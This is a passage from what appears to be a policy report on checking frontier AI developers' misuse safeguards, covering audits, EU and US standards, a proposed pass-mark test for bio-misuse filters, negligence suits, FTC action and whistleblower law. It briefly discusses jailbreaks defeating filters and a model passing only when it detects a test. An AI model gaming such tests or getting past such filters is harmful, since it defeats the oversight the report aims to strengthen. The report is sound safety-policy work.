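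Besides the problem of how they were paid, the credit rating agencies relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An honest assessor with a bad model can be as wrong as a dishonest one, and AI assessors have even less history to work from. Regulators had made things worse by writing ratings into their rules, which gave banks a reason to rely on an AAA rating without checking the investments themselves. California avoided a similar mistake by making an audit under SB 813 relevant in court but not conclusive.

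The pressure could be stronger on AI auditors than on accountants because there are so few clients. A firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees would lose a sixth of that income if one left. A large accounting firm can lose a client with little effect on its income.

Taking the choice of reviewer away from the client would remove much of this pressure. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never put the idea into practice.

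There is good evidence that assigning auditors, rather than letting companies choose them, can work. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For about half of the factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, which assessors of AI safeguards lack.

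Illinois could build a similar system on its existing law. The emergency management agency already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the Act. The legislature could let the agency collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult while few firms are qualified, especially if a developer objected to an auditor that also worked for a close competitor. Rechecking would be easier to introduce. The agency could pay a second team to repeat a small sample of each auditor's work, but the legislature would first have to give that team access to the unredacted evidence.

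## Could technical standards supply an outside yardstick?

An auditor needs a limit to compare the risk with to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Neither the US state laws nor the EU's AI Act sets one, but a technical standard might. Technical standards are documents in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or methods, and engineers use them for products such as plugs and pacemakers.

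A process standard sets out how a company should organise its work, for example by listing its risks, putting someone in charge of them and reviewing the results every year. A test-method standard describes how to measure something so that two laboratories get comparable answers. A performance standard sets the result a product has to achieve. The American testing company UL has one for safes, which, like AI safeguards, face intelligent attackers. To earn the TL-30 rating, a safe has to keep out UL's own expert attackers for 30 minutes of working time with common tools. Of the three kinds, only a performance standard could give an auditor a basis for judging whether a filter that stops 97% of attempts is good enough.

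### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

European standards are voluntary, but following one can change a company's legal position. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the main steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, stating which legal requirements the standard should cover.
2. Experts write a draft. For AI, they work in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21. Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft.
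3. The national standards bodies comment and vote on the text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

Once a standard's reference is published, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities have to prove that the company is breaking the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out that the company must still obey the law itself.

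If a standard required filters to stop 99% of a set of test attacks, a provider whose filter passed would no longer have to explain to the AI Office why 99% was enough. Officials who disagreed would need evidence that the filter left a systemic risk unmitigated, perhaps because real attackers used methods missing from the test.

Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, applies this presumption to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The presumption extends only to the duties that the standard covers, so a standard on protecting model weights would not help a provider show that its filters comply.

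### Why the Code of Practice gives less protection

Under Article 55(2), providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the current Code adequately covers the relevant duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

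*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) goes further and states that compliance with the Code provides a presumption of conformity. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 55(2) attaches the presumption to harmonised standards and not to codes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the Code the same way, and the Commission describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards". That description is slightly too narrow, because under Article 41, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, "common specifications" that the Commission writes also create a presumption.

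Whether a provider follows the Code or a harmonised standard determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider that followed the Code and accepted a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would have to justify that figure to the AI Office. If a harmonised standard set the limit at 1%, the AI Office would have to prove that a provider within the limit had still failed in its duty.

The Code has some legal value because the Commission takes commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether codes are adequate. But a favourable assessment covers only the text of the Code, so a provider could still apply it badly.

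### Where frontier AI standards stand in late 2026

The Commission's current requests cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has delayed standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. CEN and CENELEC can't avoid the delay by starting on their own, because a standard can be cited in the Official Journal only if the Commission has requested it, as CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026) explains. The delay also blocks common specifications, which the Commission can adopt only after it has asked for a standard and failed to get a suitable one.

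Waiting is defensible while the methods are changing, but the high-risk standards show how long it could then take to write a standard. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They adopted the standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). At the same pace, a frontier model standard requested in January 2027 would be adopted in early 2030, and the Commission would still have to review it.

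Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, counted 18 JTC 21 documents published and 35 in development as of July. None of the major ones it names has a title about general-purpose models. It also counted 44 published documents and 48 in development from the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Auditors can certify companies against it, but the Commission asked for a separate European standard because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions don't match the AI Act's.

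In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework applies to all kinds of AI, while its draft guidelines on misuse of foundation models directly address dangers such as biological weapons. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped Anthropic with its new filter for Claude Fable 5, has also drafted advice on running automated benchmarks. CAISI could have an informal pass mark for the models it tests before release, but the White House has kept the framework for those reviews confidential.

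Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's technical reports come closest to this subject. They describe how members assess dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they use, but they aren't formal standards.

| Document | Stage | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management (CEN-CENELEC) | Adopted July 2026 | Process |
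| prEN 18228, risk management (CEN-CENELEC) | In development in July 2026 | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | Published 2023 | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, testing of AI | In development in July 2026 | Test methods |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Published 2023 | Process |
| Guidelines on misuse of foundation models (NIST) | Second draft, January 2025 | Process |
| Guidance on automated benchmarks (CAISI) | Draft, January 2026 | Test methods |
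| Reports on capability assessments and mitigations (Frontier Model Forum) | Published 2025 | Process and test methods |

None of these documents sets a minimum performance level for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Process standards can still help, because a company that keeps orderly records of its tests is easier to audit. But a developer could follow the prescribed risk management process, document every step and still approve a filter that lets through one misuse attempt in ten.

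### Can SB 53 make a standard binding?

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't name any standard. A developer might satisfy the requirement by writing that it had studied NIST's guidelines and preferred its own tests.

A standard can become binding if the developer promises to follow it. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test its filters by a named NIST method before each release. If the developer skips the test, it has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A developer that claims to follow a standard and doesn't may also violate the ban on misleading statements. In Illinois, the annual auditor would have a specific commitment to check.

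However, the developer chooses the standard and can later remove it from its framework. The developer also decides whether to commit to a fixed edition, such as "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", or to whatever version is current. Most lawyers would probably advise naming the edition, because a promise to follow "current NIST guidance" could commit the company to requirements that NIST hasn't written yet.

SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus" either. There are so few frontier developers that one large company's refusal might prevent a consensus. If every developer used weak filters, a weak filter could count as the consensus practice. The clause encourages developers to adopt good standards once they exist, but it doesn't let anyone outside the industry impose one.

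### What a performance standard for a filter would need

Filters against biological misuse are a good candidate for a first performance standard because testers can attack them directly and count the failures. The figures below are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

The standard would start with a threat model, a description of the attackers the filter has to stop. It might cover people with no scientific training who have up to $30,000 and six months to spend. A pass would then be little evidence that the filter could stop a trained virologist, and the certificate should make that clear. The standard also has to define failure. Repeating a textbook fact about viruses wouldn't count, but helping a novice correct a mistake in a dangerous procedure probably would, even if no single sentence looks alarming.

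Experts would then write test requests to match the threat model, and an outside body would keep most of them secret. If the developer knew the requests, it could train its filter to block those without improving how well it blocks others. The outside body could publish a smaller set for practice. A filter that stopped 99.9% of the practice requests but only 90% of the secret ones would probably have been tuned to the practice set. Running the test sends the secret requests to the developer's servers, so the testers would have to replace them regularly or have the developer turn off its logs.

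A real attacker would adapt after the filter blocked a request, so testing the filter against a fixed list of requests isn't enough. The standard would also need a timed attack, like UL's test for safes. The jailbreak test in METR's example framework is one version of this.

The required result depends on how much risk is tolerable. In the earlier example, keeping the yearly risk to 0.1% means stopping 99.9% of attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a miss. If the filter misses once, they need about 4,750, and if it misses twice, about 6,300.

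The standard would also have to limit how many times a developer can retake the test. A filter that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 in a test. A developer that took the test 20 times, with fresh requests each time, would have a 64% chance of passing at least once.

A filter that blocked every message would pass too, so the standard needs a second figure for harmless requests, such as letting through at least 95% of ordinary biology questions. Testers can already produce both kinds of figure, as SecureBio did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on harmful and harmless requests, but they have no agreed minimum for either.

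A pass also needs to expire. Suppose a filter normally stops 99.9% of attempts but drops to 80% when someone publishes a new jailbreak. If the developer takes 30 days to repair it, about 17 of every 1,000 attempts get through that year instead of one. If the repair takes a day, fewer than two get through. In this example, the speed of the repair matters more than the original score. The standard should therefore require a new test after any important change to the model or filter and after any serious new jailbreak, and it should set a deadline for repairs.

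Engineers are well qualified to write almost all of this, but not to choose the 0.1%. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* describes a division of labour in which the law sets the essential results and standards specify reproducible ways to demonstrate them. Article 55 does not specify the essential result, so a technical committee that wrote 99.9% into a standard would be making a value judgement that belongs to legislators.

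### Fast-changing attacks

Critics can fairly object that a standard would be out of date before anyone finished it. In October, the Commission proposed reforms that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. By comparison, OpenAI's models went from the High cyber threshold to Critical in seven months.

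This objection is strong against a standard that prescribes a particular filter design, but weaker against one that sets the required result and lets testers update the attacks. Antivirus testing laboratories already work this way, using new malware in each round. The threat model would still become outdated, since a standard designed to stop novices would not be enough once models could help experts design new pathogens.

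Secret tests may be hard to reconcile with European law. The October proposal would also guarantee free access to standards that support EU law, following rulings by the European Court of Justice. A sensible compromise would be to publish the threat model, the method and the required result, and keep only the test requests secret. The public could then see what a pass meant, and developers would not know the specific requests in advance.

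### Who sits on the committees?

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the organisations that write these standards as industry-led. Companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, while a university or charity may struggle to send anyone. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission about the interests of JTC 21's participants and the transparency of their work. The Commission had earlier told the complainant that it couldn't share the committee's minutes broadly with the public, citing data protection and copyright.

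The process has some protections. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it and can refuse one that falls short of the law. JTC 21's inclusiveness group reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to help more people take part. The October proposal would strengthen the duty to involve small firms, academics and civil society.

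Wider participation would help less with frontier AI, because many of the people who understand the filters work for the companies that sell the models. Excluding them would produce a worse test. A safer arrangement would let them help design the test method while a public authority sets the required result and an independent laboratory keeps the test requests secret.

### What a pass can hide

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software reduced pollution only when it detected a test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A developer could mislead regulators without such cheating, by passing a biology test and letting customers assume that the model was safe in general. Even an excellent score for its filters would not measure containment, which failed in the attack on Hugging Face.

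European law limits this danger, because the presumption covers only what the standard covers and authorities can rebut it. Pouget and Zuhdi say that mature standards make expectations clear and keep compliance costs low, which is a reason to accept some imperfection. Without such standards, each provider has to guess what officials will accept.

A weak standard would be a bigger problem than an incomplete one. Under the Code, developer A from the earlier example has to justify a filter that stops only 90% of attempts. If industry persuaded a committee to set the required result at 90%, and the Commission cited the standard, A would gain a presumption of conformity and officials would have to prove that its filter was inadequate. The first standard for frontier safeguards might therefore be more useful if it covered only the test method. Regulators and customers could then compare A's filter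 with a competitor's on the same test, and the Commission could still reject both.

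## Could courts judge safeguards by a standard of reasonable care?

Even where no legislature, regulator or standards body has set a limit on risk, people hurt by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The company has a defence if it took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable actor would take given the likelihood and size of the harm and the burden of preventing it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main way of governing frontier AI until stronger regulation exists.

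### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Suppose someone with no scientific training gets past developer A's single filter, uses the model to make a pathogen and infects hundreds of people. A survivor who sues A has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** A owed her reasonable care. People normally owe this to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers, but they have no general duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. A would say the attacker created the danger, and the survivor would say A supplied the tool.
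2. **Breach.** A did not take reasonable care. This is where a court would judge the safeguards.
3. **Causation.** The attack would not have happened if A had taken proper care. A's logs might show that the attacker got a crucial step from a disguised request that a better filter would have blocked. Her case would be weaker if he could have got the same help from a competitor's model.
4. **Damage.** She suffered an actual injury.

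A could also argue that the attacker's crime broke the link between its own carelessness and the injury. Courts often reject this argument when the crime is exactly what the missing precaution should have prevented.

The last requirement greatly limits how well negligence law can address catastrophic risk. If A ran a 10% risk of catastrophe for a year and none occurred, nobody could win damages for the danger alone.

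### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a US appeals court judge, Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

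Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a safeguard's cost with the expected loss it prevents. If a safeguard costs $200 million a year and the catastrophe would cause $10 billion of harm, the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost only if it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points.

| Yearly probability without the safeguard | Yearly probability with it | Expected loss averted | Careless to leave it out? |
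|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | $250 million | Yes |
| 3% | 2% | $100 million | No |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | $100 million | No |

The safeguard is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly probability by more than two percentage points. The experts in the first and third rows agree that the safeguard would leave a risk of 0.5%. They disagree only about the risk without it, but that changes whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

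Nobody can yet measure these probabilities well. At trial, each side would hire experts who supported its figure, and a jury might have to choose between them. The jurors would also know that the catastrophe had happened, which could make it seem more predictable than it was.

Some cases would be easy despite this uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, a filter that stops 99% of attempts instead of 90% cuts the yearly risk by more than eight percentage points. For a $10 billion harm, that averts over $800 million in expected harm a year. If the better filter cost $20 million, A would be careless to go without it, even if the experts had overestimated the benefit by a factor of 40.

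The Hand formula is more lenient than Britain's ALARP rule, which excuses omitting a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Hand formula would not require a $200 million safeguard that averts $100 million of expected loss, but a British regulator might.

The formula also sets no upper limit on residual risk. If the developer in the first row adopts the safeguard and every further precaution costs more than it saves, the developer has taken reasonable care and can leave the risk at 0.5%. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% would refuse the release.

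A plaintiff could argue that keeping the model off the market was a precaution the developer could have taken. The burden of that precaution would then include everything the public would lose, such as faster vaccine research. Ramakrishnan sees this attention to wider benefits as an advantage of negligence over strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was.

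### The duties New York removed

*SB 1047*, a vetoed California bill, would have required developers to take "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. The Attorney General could have asked a court for damages or an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something).

New York briefly went further with the original RAISE Act, which AGORA reproduces. It required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from serious crimes that a model committed largely on its own. The Act also banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

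The ban mattered because even the best available safeguards may leave too much risk. A court could have ordered A to add a better filter under the first duty, but it needed the ban to keep the model off the market if no filter was good enough. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Describing its weak filter honestly would not have protected A.

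New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one that contains neither duty. The new enforcement section sets penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, and no longer mentions injunctions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the deployment ban was removed and reports that Governor Hochul signed the original only after lawmakers agreed to amend it.

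The amendment also removed a causation test that favoured developers. Under the original Act, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the attack was a foreseeable, "probable consequence" of them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the replacement as a broad standard, which requires only that a model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Frameworks therefore have to cover more risks, but the Act no longer imposes a safeguards duty that the state could enforce against a developer whose model contributed.

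Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the original duties because they gave the public "recourse against companies" that failed to protect it. Developers could fairly complain that "unreasonable risk" gave them little warning of what a court would accept. But negligence law holds most other businesses to the same uncertain standard, and New York's amendment did not exempt AI developers from negligence law.

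### What remains of due care

SB 53's finding that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" creates no duty by itself. A judge deciding whether developers owe the public a duty of care might still cite it as a sign that lawmakers expected developers to take care.

The savings clause near the end of the Act is more useful to a victim. Under this clause, reproduced in section 5(c) of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Act's duties add to those under other laws, do not relieve anyone of them, and do not limit existing rights or remedies. New York's amended law has a similar clause. A therefore couldn't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it had published and followed its framework.

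Victims can't sue for the statutory penalties, but in California they might be able to use a violation to help prove carelessness in their own lawsuits. Under section 669 of the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and lawmakers meant the law to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

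Suppose an attacker used developer B's model because B had launched it without the identity checks in its framework. B would have broken SB 53, so a victim could ask the court to presume carelessness. B would probably reply that lawmakers meant the law to create transparency, not a safety rule to protect individuals. The finding on due care would help the victim answer that. Victims of A's model would get no such presumption, because A followed its framework.

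### Can a framework or a competitor's filter prove carelessness?

Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand's court held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that courts have the final say on what care requires, even when a company follows industry custom. In March 1928, two tugs pulling coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies did not supply receivers at the time, but the court held the tugs liable anyway because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device.

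If every frontier developer used a filter that missed one attempt in ten, a jury could still find them all careless, provided a better filter was available at a reasonable cost. A court could also reject a competitor's weak safeguards as an excuse for a developer to relax its own, though OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to do so under certain conditions.

A competitor's stronger filter is good evidence that A could have done better, and it gives the jury a real price to use for B in Hand's formula. Plaintiffs in a suit over a user's suicide have already cited "effective guardrails deployed elsewhere" as evidence that OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT more safely, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). But a competitor's filter doesn't automatically set the legal minimum, since that competitor may be unusually cautious.

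A developer's own documents can also count against it. In a complaint quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman alleges she told OpenAI that a named user was breaking its usage policies by generating defamatory reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. She says OpenAI chose not to intervene. The policies help her case because they suggest that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of misuse and considered it harmful.

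A frontier AI framework could be even stronger evidence of what a developer foresaw. OpenAI has publicly classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the company would struggle to argue that a major cyberattack using the model was unforeseeable. Its safeguards report would show which weaknesses the company knew about before release.

SB 1047 would have written this use of frameworks into law. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, but none of these factors would have been conclusive. Courts can generally consider such evidence without a statute, though they differ on how much weight to give a company's internal rules.

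A court would reach a fairer result for A and B by treating a framework as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the standard itself. Under SB 53, only B broke the law, although its safeguards are much stronger than A's. In a negligence case, B could argue that its safeguards were reasonable even without the identity checks, though its broken promise would still look bad to a jury. A would have to explain why it never bought a better filter.

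### The lawsuits testing developers' care

Several current lawsuits against OpenAI concern the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the victims allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting, and that an internal safety team recommended telling the police. OpenAI's leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account instead, after which the shooter opened another.

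If this account is right, the monitoring worked but the ban was easy to evade. A phone call to the police takes almost no effort, but OpenAI would have to apply the same policy to every similar account. If only one flagged user in 1,000 were planning an attack, reporting them all would expose 999 others to a police investigation. A careful court would include that in the burden under Hand's formula, then ask whether this user stood out from the rest. The safety team's recommendation would be strong evidence that she did.

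OpenAI's leaders thought the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat, according to *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the claim that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety.

British Columbia's government filed its own suit in California on 21 September. It accuses OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting the shooting, and supplying a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province wants damages and an injunction to prevent a repeat. Tom's Hardware reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, which included the instruction to "assume best intentions".

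OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It is also fighting suits in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the Florida plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

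Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because manufacturers can be strictly liable for defective products. Plaintiffs often plead both strict liability and negligence in case one fails. The complaint in *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for example, combines strict product liability with negligent design and negligent failure to warn.

None of these cases involves a biological weapon or a capability threshold. But if judges decide that a developer owes reasonable care to strangers whom its users attack, victims of a larger attack could rely on the same reasoning. The Tumbler Ridge cases could also show how a jury reacts when leaders overrule a safety team. OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive do so when approving a model for release.

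### Consumer protection and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false safety claims, without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2024, it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC could similarly challenge a developer that advertised a filter as nearly perfect when its own red team often got past it.

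The rule against unfair practices comes closer to a test of whether safeguards are adequate. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Like Hand's formula, this test weighs harm against the burden of preventing it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the agency use the rule against a hotel group after hackers stole customers' payment details.

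These powers have limits. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a "reasonable" data security programme, because it found the order too vague to enforce. An order for "adequate" AI safeguards could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to specify measures such as identity checks or a deadline for fixing jailbreaks. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair practices, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. It would also have to connect the case to consumers, but most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model.

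States have their own consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm. They want civil penalties and court orders to stop misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving protections such as parental controls.

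Some of the states' demands go well beyond advertising. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a licensing law does. The judge would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment without an agreed test.

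### Can courts prevent a catastrophe they could never compensate?

The main objection to relying on courts is that they usually act after the harm, and few companies could pay for a catastrophe. But the prospect of paying damages can make developers more careful beforehand. The sums can be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI. Suits over smaller harms may also improve safeguards against larger ones, since both kinds of safeguard depend on filters, monitoring and account bans.

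Deterrence weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly risk by one percentage point averts $10 billion of expected loss to society but at most $500 million of expected liability for the developer, because it can't lose more than it has. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, a court would call the developer careless for omitting it, yet the developer would save money by doing so.

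Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing risks, because their findings could help a plaintiff. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 partly counter this, but a developer can still choose not to run a test that might reveal a risk. For this reason, Ramakrishnan considers tort law inadequate on its own. He wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

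Insurance could help with both problems. An insurer would have money to pay victims and could demand outside tests or charge more for a weak filter. But it would have to estimate the same uncertain probability as the jury, and it would cap its payout. The US nuclear industry handles such caps by sharing the cost. Each plant operator buys about $500 million of private coverage, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool that brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI could cover the $10 billion harm in the earlier example but less than 2% of a $1 trillion one. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires developers to carry insurance.

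Of these remedies, only an injunction could prevent a release. To get one, a plaintiff usually has to show that serious harm is likely without it. In federal court, the threatened injury must also be concrete and imminent, which is hard to show for a 1% yearly risk that everyone shares.

State officials are better placed to seek a court order. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General seek orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. The Attorney General might use it against a developer that broke SB 53, although a court would have to decide whether SB 53's own penalties rule that out. A case against A, which broke no promise, would have to rest on unfairness. Either way, the Attorney General would need evidence before the launch and, after the LabMD ruling, would be wise to specify the missing safeguard.

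## Can employees act as a check on inadequate safeguards?

Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous release needs evidence before launch, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its published safety report, as the Midas Project did for GPT-5.3-Codex. But if a manager cuts a three-week red-team exercise to four days, or a chief executive overrules a safety committee, employees may be the only people who know.

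In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. By then the test was more than a year old, and neither company had told the public that Microsoft had skipped the review.

### Whom California protects

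SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code as section 1107.1, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Red-teamers, engineers who build misuse filters and staff who guard the model weights almost certainly qualify. Salespeople do not. Outside contractors are also excluded, because the section protects only employees. It is unclear whether it protects former employees.

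The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The section doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, foreign regulators or outside evaluators. It wouldn't protect an OpenAI engineer who raised a concern with Apollo, one of the company's embedded assessors.

The employee also needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

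- **Danger:** the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- **Violation:** the developer has broken SB 53, for example by not following its own framework.

Other employees can still report violations under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Suppose a product manager at developer B knows the company is about to launch without the identity checks it promised. She probably isn't a covered employee, but she can report the broken promise. A product manager at developer A, which promised only one weak filter and switched it on, has no violation to report, so neither section protects her if she reports that the filter is dangerously weak.

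Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. This could help a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which otherwise learns about safeguards mainly from the executives it oversees. A quarterly schedule is slow, though, when a launch may be days away.

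An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who is sincere but badly mistaken may therefore have no protection if managers identify them.

In court, the employee must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because companies rarely write down that they fired someone for speaking up. A court can also block a dismissal while the case continues, and it must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

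### When the company has kept its promises

Suppose an engineer on A's red team thinks its filter is too weak. In the earlier invented example, about 100 attempts a year get past the filter, which makes the yearly risk of catastrophe about 10%, but A has complied with its framework.

She should first check what A has told the public. If A announced that its filter reliably prevents misuse, her test results may give her reasonable cause to believe that the statement was misleading and so violated SB 53. But if A described the filter honestly, she can rely only on the danger ground.

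"Specific" probably means the employee has to identify the model, the weakness and how it could lead to harm. A report that disguised requests get past the filter one time in ten and produce usable instructions for making a pathogen would probably be enough, but a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly wouldn't.

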